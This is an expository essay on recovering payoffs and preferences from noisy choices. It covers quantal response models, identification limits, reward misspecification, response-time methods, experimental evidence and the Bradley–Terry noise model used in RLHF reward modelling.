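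A learner can get even the ranking of payoffs wrong if some options are noisier than others. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, three options have payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, and independent Gaussian noise with variances of 10, 0.01 and 0.01. The agent practically never picks the middle option, because the third almost always beats it, but picks the worst option whenever its noise is high enough. They say this happens about half the time, though it works out to about 26% with their numbers. A learner using the logit formula would rank the worst option above the middle one.

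### What survives without a shape

A learner can recover some cardinal information while assuming very little about the noise, if it knows what the payoffs depend on. Suppose a commuter chooses between a bus and a faster but more expensive train, and the learner assumes only that the noise is equally likely to favour either. Under that assumption, she takes the train more than half the time exactly when the time it saves is worth more to her than the extra fare. If she usually takes a train that saves ten minutes when it costs less than £2 extra, and usually doesn't when it costs more, ten minutes are worth £2 to her. The noise can otherwise have any distribution, and can be larger on some days than on others.

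Charles Manski introduced the method based on this assumption, which econometricians call maximum score estimation. It is far less efficient than fitting a logit model because its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a logit model.

The method also discards the exact choice frequencies, which are what made noise useful. It uses only whether a frequency is above or below one half, so 69% and 90% count as the same evidence. The cardinal information comes from the varying fares and journey times, much as it did in the standard gamble.

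### Noise that can explain anything

If the learner drops even that assumption, it can infer nothing about payoffs from choices made from a single set of options. This follows from a theorem by Haile and colleagues, which shows that with suitable noise, any payoffs can produce any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen. Goeree and colleagues illustrate the proof with two options.

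Suppose the commuter's average payoff is 1 for the train and 2 for the bus. On 90% of days something raises her payoff for the train by 2, and on the other 10% something lowers it by 18. These shifts average zero, so they don't change which option is better on average. But she takes the train on 90% of days, because on those days it is worth 3. A learner who saw only her choices could not tell that the bus was better on average.

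Requiring the two options to have identically distributed noise doesn't prevent this if the shifts can be related. Suppose the bus's shift is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 20, and the train's shift is that number plus 2, with 20 subtracted if the total exceeds 20. Both shifts then have the same distribution, but the train's is larger by 2 on 90% of days and smaller by 18 on the rest.

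Haile and colleagues call the consequence worse than a failure of identification, because the data "contain no information whatsoever about underlying payoffs". They add that this matters little in most experiments on quantal response equilibrium, where the experimenter sets the payoffs. It matters a great deal to a learner trying to infer the payoffs.

Goeree and colleagues reply that such noise makes no economic sense, and propose four requirements to exclude it. The agent must have some chance of choosing every option, its choice probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs, it must choose an option more often when that option's payoff rises, and it must choose better options more often than worse ones. In one version of matching pennies with known payoffs, only a sixth of the possible combinations of behaviour satisfy these requirements.

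With the last requirement, a learner who doesn't know the payoffs can again recover their ranking, because the option the agent chooses most often must be the best. The learner still can't recover the gaps between payoffs, because countless curves satisfy all four requirements. The last requirement also excludes the agent whose options are unequally noisy, so the learner needs a reason to believe that it holds.

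### Payoffs and biases together

Quantal response models assume that an agent chooses actions with higher payoffs more often. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer without this assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the rewards into behaviour and includes any biases. The learner knows the agent's complete policy and tries to infer both parts.

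Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the agent might follow that policy whatever its rewards are. If a commuter always takes the train, she may like it and choose well, she may hate it and always choose the worst option, or she may have no preference and take it by reflex. Seeing her in more environments may not help, because the same three explanations fit her behaviour in each.

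Noise doesn't remove the problem, because the quantal response formula gives the same probabilities if the signs of λ and all the payoffs are flipped. The learner could still work out the ratio between the payoff gaps in two pairs of options, but the agent might prefer the option it chooses less often in each pair. The learner can rule this out only by assuming that λ is positive.

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function, and argue as follows:

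1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. An explanation therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A short program can turn the policy into a useless explanation. For example, it can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. This explanation is therefore about as simple as any.
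3. Reversing all the rewards, and having the planner reverse them back, takes only a few more symbols. So the true explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

The learner could lose a lot by acting on its guess. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever the learner does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss.

The argument depends on the programming language. In an artificial language, the true explanation could have the shortest program of all, and there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the useless explanations. Such an account would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. If the conjecture is false, a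 sensible account might be as simple as the useless ones, but simplicity would still not distinguish it from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think inferring preferences is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and these judgments often agree, so people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". Even a weak one can rule out a lot. For example, if we assume that an agent is more likely to choose better options, the commuter can't hate the train or be indifferent.

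That assumption still allows an agent who wants to do exactly what it does. To rule this out, the learner must also assume something about the rewards, for example that they depend on outcomes and not on the actions themselves. The learner could instead try to learn the biases from data. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites a 2019 study in which Shah and others tried to do this using behaviour in many similar tasks, and concluded that it is hard without prior knowledge.

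### When the noise model is almost right

A small error in the learner's noise model can cause a large error in the payoffs it recovers. Suppose λ times the payoff gap is 0.5 for one pair of options and 10 for another, and the agent also chooses at random 2% of the time. A learner that doesn't know about the random choices would calculate log-odds of 0.49 and 4.6. It would get the small gap almost exactly right but underestimate the large one by more than half.

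Hong and colleagues prove that the worst case is much worse than this. When the agent can choose from a continuous range of actions, then for any data set and any noise model, there is an agent whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose reward is very different from the one the learner infers. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

In one example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and prefers high numbers if its reward parameter θ is high. The learner sees one choice. The agent behaves as the learner's model predicts unless θ is below 0.001. In that case, it is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny window around the one the learner saw. The window can be so narrow that the agent still almost never picks a number inside it, so its behaviour hardly differs from the model. If the number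 the learner saw is close to 1, the learner infers a high θ, but someone who knew how the agent really behaved would infer a θ below 0.001.

Real people are unlikely to be irrational at exactly the points that the learner happens to observe, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. Under a further assumption they prove a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's behaviour and the model, a standard measure of how much their choice probabilities differ. The assumption is that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again.

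The bound can be very loose because c may be tiny. For a quantal responder with two options, the curvature is λ²p(1 − p), which is also the information each choice gives about the gap. The constant c is about 1,700 times smaller when λ times the gap can be as large as 10 than when it is at most 2.4.

Hong and colleagues also bound D for particular biases, and these bounds can be loose too. If the agent has two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.89, the bound on D is 3.6. D would be that large if the learner's model gave a probability of about 3% to an action that the agent always takes.

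The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more reassuring than the bounds. Simulated agents underestimated how often they would slip on a grid, valued the future too little, or were still learning to land a spacecraft in a video game. The learner treated them all as noisily optimal, and its error grew gradually as their behaviour moved away from that model. The researchers then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The learner inferred the reward steadily more accurately as its model of the players moved from near-optimal play towards the imitation.

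In each of these tests the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits the agent's behaviour best, which rules out the usual case where several rewards fit a planner's behaviour equally well.

Skalse and Abate keep that ambiguity and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. If the learner has the discount factor or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong, the reward function it infers can differ from the true one by at least one half.

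In the car example, suppose the commuter's discount factor is 0.89 and the learner assumes 0.9. One reward function that fits her choices under this assumption gives her an extra 900 for a service, after which the car is worth 1,000 less to her. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss is worth 900 now and cancels the extra 900. At 0.89 the loss is worth only 890, so every service leaves her with a bonus of 10. A learner who adopted this reward function would conclude that monthly services are much better than none, although under her own rewards they are much worse.

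The rewards in this example are far larger than the gaps that show up in her behaviour. If the learner considered only rewards under which the two conditions of the car differ in value by at most 2, the leftover bonus would be at most 0.02. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might help, but point out that the learner would have to be sure the restriction didn't exclude the true reward.

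They also prove that under standard noise models, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can lead to almost the largest possible error. But the harm from such an error can be small. At a λ of 7.6, an agent that prefers A to B by 0.01 picks A 51.9% of the time, and one with the opposite preference picks it 48.1% of the time. A learner that confuses the two gets the ranking backwards, which counts as the maximum error on their scale, but the agent would lose only 0.01.

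Assuming perfect rationality is riskier than assuming noise. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), shows that a learner who assumes optimal behaviour has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way, while the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of misspecification. One reason is that even when the agent is optimal, its behaviour does not determine how the other policies rank.

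A learner can also be wrong about which options the agent had. If it believes the train was running on a day when it wasn't, it will interpret the commuter's bus trip as a preference for the bus. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in extreme cases such mistakes push the learner towards the opposite of the true reward. Chan and colleagues similarly found in simulations that treating a biased agent as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring its behaviour.

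### Calibration and varied games

One remedy is to measure the noise where the payoffs are known. If an experimenter pays people for their choices, the payoffs are amounts of money, and Haile and colleagues note that λ is then easy to estimate. The learner can use that λ to convert log-odds into payoff gaps in settings where the payoffs are unknown.

Calibration assumes λ is the same in both places. If people have a λ of 7.6 in the laboratory and 3.8 on a hurried journey to work, the learner will underestimate every payoff gap on the journey by half. Haile and colleagues list several studies in which the best-fitting noise level changed with the size of the payoffs or with the players' experience. Calibration also assumes a person's payoff is just the money, which isn't true of anyone who dislikes risk.

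Hoelzemann and colleagues do not assume the payoffs or the shape of the noise in advance. They have each person play a series of games with different amounts of money at stake, and assume that the person's payoff for a given amount and the distribution of the noise are the same in every game. They prove that the learner can recover both if the amounts vary enough. For example, if two different changes in the stakes have the same effect on a player's choices, they must be worth the same to that player.

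The series of games has more equations than unknowns, so the learner can test whether any quantal response model fits. When Hoelzemann and colleagues applied the method to people playing matching pennies, the estimated noise was clearly not logit.

The method needs an experimenter who can change the stakes, and it works only if the noise stays the same when the stakes change. Haile and colleagues call this assumption "invariance" and consider it strong. If larger stakes led to larger errors, the learner would mistake the change in errors for a property of the payoffs. In games, changing one player's stakes also changes how the opponents behave, which can make it hard to produce enough variation.

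### Response times

A learner can also record how long the agent takes to choose, since close decisions tend to be slow. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which the evidence for one option over another follows a random walk with constant drift v equal to the payoff gap. The agent chooses when the walk first reaches a boundary at b or −b. A larger payoff gap makes choices faster and more accurate, while a larger b makes them slower and more accurate.

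*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that this is the logit model if one ignores the response times. The probability of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)), so 2b takes the place of λ. But the average response time is (b/v) · tanh(bv), which depends on b and v differently, so the choice probability and the average time together can separate the gap from the noise.

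Suppose two people each pick A over B 90% of the time, but one takes 0.73 seconds on average and the other takes 2.9. Under the model, the first person has a gap of 1.1 and a b of 1, and the second has a gap of 0.55 and a b of 2, so the second cares half as much about getting A rather than B but is twice as careful. A learner who saw only their choices couldn't tell them apart.

Response times are especially useful for large gaps, where mistakes are too rare to measure. Decisions keep getting faster as the gap grows, even when the agent never errs. When λ times the gap is 10, the learner needs about 22,000 choices to estimate the gap to within 10% from choices alone, but only about 20 decisions if it knows b and can time each one exactly.

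Decision time is hard to measure exactly because the recorded time includes reading the options and pressing a button. With a b of 1 and a gap of 5, the decision itself takes 0.2 seconds. A learner who counted another 0.3 seconds of reading as part of the decision would estimate the gap at 2.

Comparing people is still a problem. The model fixes the size of the random steps and sets the drift equal to the payoff gap, so if one person takes in information faster than another, the learner will mistake that speed for caring more.

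*Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows how a learner can recover the agent's ranking of options from choices and response times without assuming anything about the distribution of the noise. It does assume that the agent decides faster when the difference in payoff, including the noise at that moment, is larger. For each possible time limit, the learner counts how often the agent chose A and how often it chose B within that limit. If A was chosen more often than B at every limit, A must have the higher average payoff.

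This works because the choices made within a time limit are those in which the momentary difference was above some threshold. If the differences above each threshold favour A at least as often as B, the average must favour A. The commuter who takes the train on 90% of days but prefers the bus on average fails the test. She chooses the bus quickly, on days when the train would be dreadful, and the train slowly, so the bus is ahead at short time limits. The learner can't tell which she prefers, but it doesn't wrongly conclude that she prefers the train.

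The learner can infer more with stronger assumptions about the noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that if the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between options the agent has never compared. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, the learner can predict how often the agent will choose each option.

Response times can also correct the distortion from pooling different people. Suppose that 75% of a group prefer A by 0.5 and 25% prefer B by 2. B is better on average, but with a b of 1 the group picks A 55% of the time. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) give quick choices more weight, so the minority's fast choices of B count for more. They prove that when b is known, the weighted average equals the true average gap between A and B whatever the mix of preferences, even if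 each person makes only one anonymous choice.

If the decision boundary b is unknown, the learner can estimate it from the quickest responses, since a high boundary makes very fast decisions extremely rare. In simulations and on data about choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later, this worked about as well as knowing b, while a method that used only the choices had an error that more data did not remove. The proof requires everyone to have the same b, because otherwise an impulsive person with weak preferences would look like a careful person with strong ones.

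### Agents who know they are being watched

An agent who benefits from being misunderstood can choose its errors to mislead the learner. In the game that Letchford and colleagues use, the leader's best commitment is to play up half the time, which gives her 3.5 and the follower 0.5. Suppose he knows that she is learning, and plays right only when she plays up at most 10% of the time. She would infer that he gains nine times as much from left when she plays up as he does from right when she plays down. Her best commitment would then seem to be playing up 10% of the time, which gives her 3.1 and him 0.9. Noise doesn't protect her, because he can also imitate the mistakes that a quantal responder with those invented payoffs would make. While she is learning, he loses something whenever she plays up between 10% and 50% of the time, because he has to choose left when right would give him more.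 A short-sighted follower wouldn't accept that loss, but one who expects to face her commitment for years might.

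## Do real people's errors reflect their payoffs?

A learner can measure payoff gaps from people's errors only if people err less often when the gap is larger. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee found early evidence of this in an experiment in 1948 and 1949. They offered each person five-cent bets with different prizes, repeating each bet many times. People accepted gradually more often as the prize rose, whereas a perfectly rational person would refuse every bet with a prize below some threshold and accept every bet above it. Mosteller and Nogee took the prize that a person accepted half the time as the point of indifference, and built that person's utility curve from such points. Economists usually credit them with the observation that measurements of preferences are noisy, according to *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026).

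Mosteller and Nogee used the noise only to find points of indifference. To turn any other choice frequency into a payoff gap, a learner also needs to know λ. Wu and colleagues cite a value of 7.6 from two studies, published in 2010 and 2011, in which people played the attacker in security games. They also give a range of 4 to 16, which comes from studies of simple two-player games published between 1960 and 1995. The table shows what these values imply for two options whose payoffs differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

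| λ | How often people choose the better option | Gap a learner would infer if they chose it 68% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 0.19 |
| 7.6 | 68% | 0.10 |
| 16 | 83% | 0.05 |

So a learner could infer a gap of 0.05 or one nearly four times as large from the same behaviour, depending on which laboratory estimate it uses.

Rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1 also hides an assumption. If the largest prize in a game is $10, a rescaled λ of 7.6 is 0.76 per dollar. In a game whose largest prize is $1,000, the learner could keep λ at 0.76 per dollar, which is 760 after rescaling, or keep the rescaled λ at 7.6. The first choice assumes that people's errors depend on the money at stake, and the second that they depend on the money relative to the largest prize. A good fit in one game doesn't show which assumption is right.

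### Bidders with known values

A stricter test is to assign people their payoffs, estimate those payoffs from behaviour as if they were unknown, and compare the two. *Are structural estimates of auction models reasonable?* (Bajari and Hortaçsu, 2005) does this with data from experimental first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. The experimenters told each bidder what the item was worth to her. A lower bid would bring her more profit if she won but a smaller chance of winning. The paper estimates the bidders' values under four models. In the first, bidders respond perfectly to each other and are indifferent to risk. The second is the same except that bidders are averse to risk. In the third, bidders are still learning, and in the fourth, they follow quantal response.

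The value a learner infers can depend a lot on the choice of model. Suppose a bidder bids $20 against two rivals, each equally likely to bid anything from $0 to $24, so a bid of b wins with probability (b/24)². If the model takes her payoff to be her profit, her best bid is two-thirds of her value, and the learner infers a value of $30. If the model takes her to be risk averse, with a payoff equal to the square root of her profit, her best bid is four-fifths of her value, and the learner infers $25.

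Bajari and Hortaçsu concluded that the model with risk aversion, in which bidders make no mistakes, could produce reasonable estimates of the assigned values. This result supports describing bidders' attitude to risk correctly over adding noise. But it is weak evidence against learning from noise in general, because a bid is a number from a wide range, and a learner can calculate a rational bidder's value from a single bid, as in the example. An error-free choice between two options provides far less information.

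### Equal gaps, unequal errors

The main objection to reading payoffs from errors is that people also err more when two options are hard to compare. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a 1969 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Edward Russo showed pairs of rectangles to prison inmates in Michigan and asked which had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but 67% of the time over the one with a very different shape. A learner using the log-odds formula would conclude that the first difference in area was about 2.4 times the second, although the two were equal.

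The same thing happens with payoffs. He and Natenzon also report a 2012 experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer with 21 students. For each student, the researchers adjusted a safe lottery and a risky one until the student chose each about half the time, so the two had roughly equal payoffs. They then compared both with two further lotteries, an "improved" one that was clearly better than the safe lottery and a "worsened" one that was clearly worse than it.

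| Comparison | Share choosing the first | Gap inferred with λ = 7.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Improved over safe | 95% | 0.39 |
| Improved over risky | 78% | 0.17 |
| Safe over worsened | 96% | 0.42 |
| Risky over worsened | 67% | 0.09 |

Since the safe and risky lotteries are worth about the same, the true gaps in the top two rows should be about equal, and so should those in the bottom two. But a logit learner would infer very different gaps. It would also estimate the gap between the improved and worsened lotteries as 0.81 if it added up the comparisons with the safe lottery, but as 0.26 if it added up those with the risky one.

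He and Natenzon illustrate the reason with an old example. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle, but still can't decide between it and the pony. The bell is easy to notice when it is the only difference between two bicycles, but hard to notice among the many differences between a bicycle and a pony.

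Their model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, adds a measure of these differences. The probability of choosing option i over option j is

P(i over j) = F((u_i − u_j) / d(i, j))

where F is a rising curve and d(i, j) is a distance between the options. As on a map, the direct distance between two options is never longer than a detour through a third. The logit formula is the special case in which every pair is equally far apart.

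A learner can test for unequal distances without knowing any payoffs. If someone picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, any model in which errors depend only on payoff gaps requires them to pick A over C more than 80% of the time. He and Natenzon prove that their model requires only a rate above 60%, and that behaviour fits the model if and only if it always passes this weaker test. The rectangle and lottery choices pass the weaker test and fail the stronger one, as do the mating choices of female túngara frogs, which preferred call B to call A 63% of the time, A to C 84% of the time, and B to C 69% of the time.

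If the learner doesn't know the distances, it loses most of the cardinal information. The commuter in the earlier example takes the train over the bus 69% of the time, the bus over walking 90% of the time, and the train over walking 95% of the time. If F is the logit curve and the distances are equal, her payoff gap between the bus and walking is 2.75 times her gap between the train and the bus. With the same F but any distances that obey the rule about detours, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 13.

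### Predicting which comparisons are hard

The learner can narrow this range if it can calculate the distances from the options' features. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose that a comparison is hard when it involves large trade-offs. For options with several features, they divide the payoff gap by the sum of one option's advantages and disadvantages over the other, each weighted by how much it matters. The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good on every feature, and near 0 when large advantages and disadvantages almost cancel.

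An earlier version of the paper, *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (2024), gives three phone plans as an example. For a customer who uses 12 GB a month, they work out as follows.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per GB | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $11.00 | $3.35 | $51.20 |
| B | $32.00 | $1.60 | $51.20 |
| C | $10.50 | $4.45 | $63.90 |

Plans A and B are both $12.70 cheaper than C. Choosing A over C means paying 50 cents more in fees to save $13.20 on data, so the ratio of the net saving to the sum of the two differences is 12.70/13.70, or 0.93. Choosing B over C means paying $21.50 more in fees to save $34.20 on data, and the ratio is 12.70/55.70, or 0.23.

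Shubatt and Yang tested the idea on 662 pairs of phone plans. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and could earn a bonus that depended on how much they saved the customer. Every choice therefore had a right answer and a known payoff gap. In the earlier version, participants chose the more expensive plan about 5% of the time when the ratio was highest and more than 30% when it was lowest. They were also slower and less confident on the low-ratio problems. These patterns remained when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the size of the saving, so small payoff gaps can't explain them.

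Suppose people err 5% of the time when choosing between A and C, and 30% when choosing between B and C. A learner that estimated λ from the first comparison and applied it to the second would infer that B saves $3.65, when it actually saves $12.70. Calibrating λ on known payoffs doesn't help if the comparisons used for calibration are easier than the others.

Under a model based on this ratio, a learner also can't infer the overall stakes from errors. Doubling every price doubles both the saving and the trade-offs, so the ratio and the error rate stay the same.

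But errors would still reveal how people weigh one feature against another. Suppose the train saves the commuter ten minutes and costs £2 more than the bus. If ten minutes are worth £t to her, the ratio is (t − 2)/(t + 2). A learner who knows how error rates depend on the ratio can infer it from the commuter's error rate. If the ratio is one third, t is 4. A perfectly rational commuter would take the train every time, and the learner could infer only that t is more than 2. So noise can help a learner even when errors depend on the difficulty of the comparison, if the learner models that difficulty correctly.

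That model seems to work fairly well. Shubatt and Yang report that it accounts for 70% of the predictable variation in the phone-plan choices. They found similar patterns in choices between lotteries and between payments at different dates, where the model accounts for over 90%. There they had to estimate people's preferences from the same kind of choices, so the phone plans are the cleaner test.

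### People who are unsure what they want

Difficulty can also push answers in a consistent direction. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, found that when people were unsure which decision was best for them, their decisions responded much less to the actual probabilities and moved towards an intermediate option. Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) explain that in Enke and Graeber's model, this uncertainty comes partly from noise in people's deliberation. When updating their beliefs, for example, people may find the calculation hard and rely more on a mental default.

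Suppose someone says that a 10% chance of $100 is worth $20 to her, and a 90% chance is worth $80. A learner might conclude that she likes long shots and dislikes small risks of losing. But she might care only about the average winnings, and give a quarter of the weight in each answer to a default of $50. In that case, asking her again and averaging the answers would not correct the learner's mistake.

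Shubatt and Yang show that a learner can even get the ranking wrong in this way. They asked 151 people about pairs of lotteries such as a 98% chance of $4.50 and a 19% chance of $23.50. When people chose between the lotteries directly, they usually took the safer one. When they priced each lottery in money, they valued the riskier one more on average. Other participants stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each lottery, and they gave a higher chance for the safer one.

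Shubatt and Yang's explanation is that people can easily compare a near-certain $4.50 with sums of money, but struggle to do so with a small chance of $23.50, so they price it closer to the middle of the list of prices on offer. People reported more uncertainty about the riskier lotteries when pricing them in money, and less when using chances of winning. A learner could therefore ask people how sure they are, and give less weight to the answers they doubt.

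### One undecided person or two decided groups

Many data sets contain one choice from each of many people. Suppose 70% choose A and 30% choose B. A learner that assumes everyone has the same payoffs and a λ of 7.6 would infer that they all prefer A by 0.11. But the same split would arise at that λ if 71% of people preferred A by 0.5 and 29% preferred B by 0.5, since each person would choose their favourite about 98% of the time. The average gap would then be 0.21 in favour of A, nearly twice what the learner inferred. Giving everyone A instead of B would be slightly better for all of them in the first case, but much worse for 29% of them in the second.

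Asking everyone the same question twice would tell these cases apart. If p is a person's probability of choosing A, their two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). About 42% of people would change their answer in the first case and about 4% in the second, so 20 people would usually be enough. Two answers per person also show how much p varies across the population, though estimating one person's p takes many more answers. If the learner has response times, quick choices of both A and B would also suggest two groups with strong preferences.

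A changed answer isn't always an error. As Rawat and Rust note, the observer doesn't see everything the agent sees, and the commuter may take the bus only when her bag is heavy. To rule this out, the learner could repeat the question immediately, before the commuter's circumstances change. Much of the lottery data Shubatt and Yang used came from people who faced the same problem several times in a row. These people still changed their answers on about 16% of the easiest problems and nearly 30% of the hardest, although some of them may have switched for variety.

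A repeated answer also doesn't prove that a person prefers what she chose. On the hardest phone-plan problems, participants picked the wrong plan more than 30% of the time. If every participant had the same 30% chance of error each time, they would have given two different answers to 42% of repeated problems. The actual figure was just over 20%. Some participants may have remembered their first answer, but others probably made the same mistake twice, for example by looking only at the monthly fee. All of them had the same incentive to find the cheaper plan. A learner without this information would probably infer differences in taste from the lasting differences in their choices.

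### Choices and prices from the same person

People seem more averse to risk when they choose between lotteries than when they price them. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that noise and differences between people can produce this pattern even when preferences are stable. So the pattern is not enough to conclude, as some have, that people have no stable preferences, in which case a learner would have nothing to recover.

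Suppose 60% of a group prefer a safe lottery to a risky one, but are much noisier when they price lotteries than when they choose between them. They choose the safe lottery 90% of the time but price it higher only 55% of the time. The other 40% prefer the risky lottery, and they choose the safe one or price it higher only 10% of the time in each case. Overall, the group chooses the safe lottery 58% of the time but prices it higher only 37% of the time. The choices therefore suggest that most people prefer the safe lottery, and the prices suggest that most prefer the risky one, although nobody's preferences have changed.

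O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of the two percentages are consistent with stable preferences, and applied the test to 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent papers. In 70% to 80% of them, people favoured the safe option more often when choosing between the options than when pricing them. But even under the strictest assumptions about noise, the results were clearly incompatible with stable preferences in only 20% of the older experiments and 12% of the newer ones.

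The newer experiments recorded both choices and prices from the same people, which allowed a much more powerful test. O'Donoghue and colleagues divided these data into 84 groups and assumed that both preferences and noise follow a bell curve. They rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the groups, though some of these rejections may mean only that the bell-curve assumption is wrong.

The direction of the difference depended on the lottery. When people compared a certain amount with a lottery, they tended to be more averse to risk in choices than in prices if the lottery had two possible outcomes, but more averse in prices if it had three. A learner that estimated someone's aversion to risk from one kind of question could therefore overestimate or underestimate the aversion she would show in another.

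## What does this mean for AI systems that learn from noisy choices or make them?

Chatbot developers recover payoffs from people's choices as a routine part of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model, a program that gives each response a score, to these judgements, and then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The usual noise model is the Bradley–Terry formula, which is quantal response with two options. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, write the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ as

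P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

where r is the score. There is no λ because the scale of the scores absorbs it. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded judgements most likely.

The best-fitting difference between two scores is again the log-odds, which is 2.2 if nine out of ten people prefer the first response and 0.4 if six out of ten do. If all ten do, no finite difference fits best, because a larger one always fits slightly better. The judgements therefore determine the size of a difference only if people disagree with each other or with themselves. (The conflicting judgements need not concern the same pair, since a reward model can generalise from similar ones.)

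The size of the difference in reward affects the next step of training, in which developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. If the penalty has weight w, the ideal chatbot gives each response with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/w), where r is the response's reward. When w is 1, a difference of 2.2 multiplies the odds of the better response by nine, while a difference of 0.4 multiplies them by only 1.5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, fits the chatbot's own probabilities to the judgements without a separate reward model, but it uses the same formula and so depends on the same noise.

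### Judging outcomes or decisions

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two accounts of how people judge short clips of an agent's behaviour. In the first, people judge a clip by its partial return, the total reward collected during the clip. In the second, they judge it by regret, the long-run reward the agent's actions lost compared with the best available actions. Either quantity can go into the logistic formula.

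Suppose an agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or take a gamble that is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if the win is above 10. Judges who compare clips by partial return and never err always prefer a clip of the win to a safe clip, and a safe clip to a clip of the loss. Their preferences are the same whether the win is 9 or 11, so the learner can't tell from them whether the agent should gamble.

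If judges choose noisily, a learner can work out whether they prefer the win to the safe clip more strongly than they prefer the safe clip to the loss. If λ is 0.1, judges prefer the safe clip to the loss 73% of the time. They prefer the win to the safe clip 75% of the time if the win is worth 11, and 71% if it is worth 9. About 4,000 judgements of each pair would be enough to tell 75% from 73%.

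If the win is worth 11, judges who go by regret prefer both gambling clips to the safe one, even the clip in which the agent loses, because gambling was the right decision. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of these judgements determines which policies are optimal, with or without noise, because the judges have already taken the risk into account. But without noise, their judgements are the same whether the win is worth 11 or 1,000.

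Noise also doesn't fix every problem with partial return. Suppose an agent loses 1 for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for each step would make it avoid the goal forever, because it would then gain 1 per step. But the difference in partial return between two clips of equal length stays the same, so the judgements do too, however noisy they are.

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 judgements from 50 people about clips of a delivery van. The average log loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret predicted the judgements better, although neither model was very accurate. Both models led to near-optimal driving when there was plenty of data, but regret did so more often when there was little.

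*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a learner that assumes people choose by partial return when they actually choose by regret. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), such a learner recovers the long-run loss from each action instead of its immediate reward. The learner can use these losses to choose well in the original environment, but they can mislead it if the consequences of actions change, as the car owner's shaped rewards can.

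### When nearly everyone agrees

Near-unanimous judgements, like rare errors, are a poor guide to the size of a difference. If two responses are equally good, an error of one percentage point in the estimated win rate changes the estimated difference in scores by 0.04. If the true difference is 5, so that the better response wins 99.3% of the time, the same error changes the estimate by about 1.5. The number of judgements needed to guarantee the performance of earlier algorithms that collect judgements during training therefore grew exponentially with R_max, the range of the rewards. Chen and colleagues point out that this range is large whenever one response is clearly better than another, as when a question has only one correct answer.

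The proposed solution is to have people compare new responses with a response of similar quality, instead of one from the original chatbot. Suppose two new responses have scores of 8 and 10. Against a response from the original chatbot with a score of 0, they win 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, so it takes a huge number of judgements to tell them apart. Against a response with a score of 9, they win 27% and 73% of the time, so it takes far fewer.

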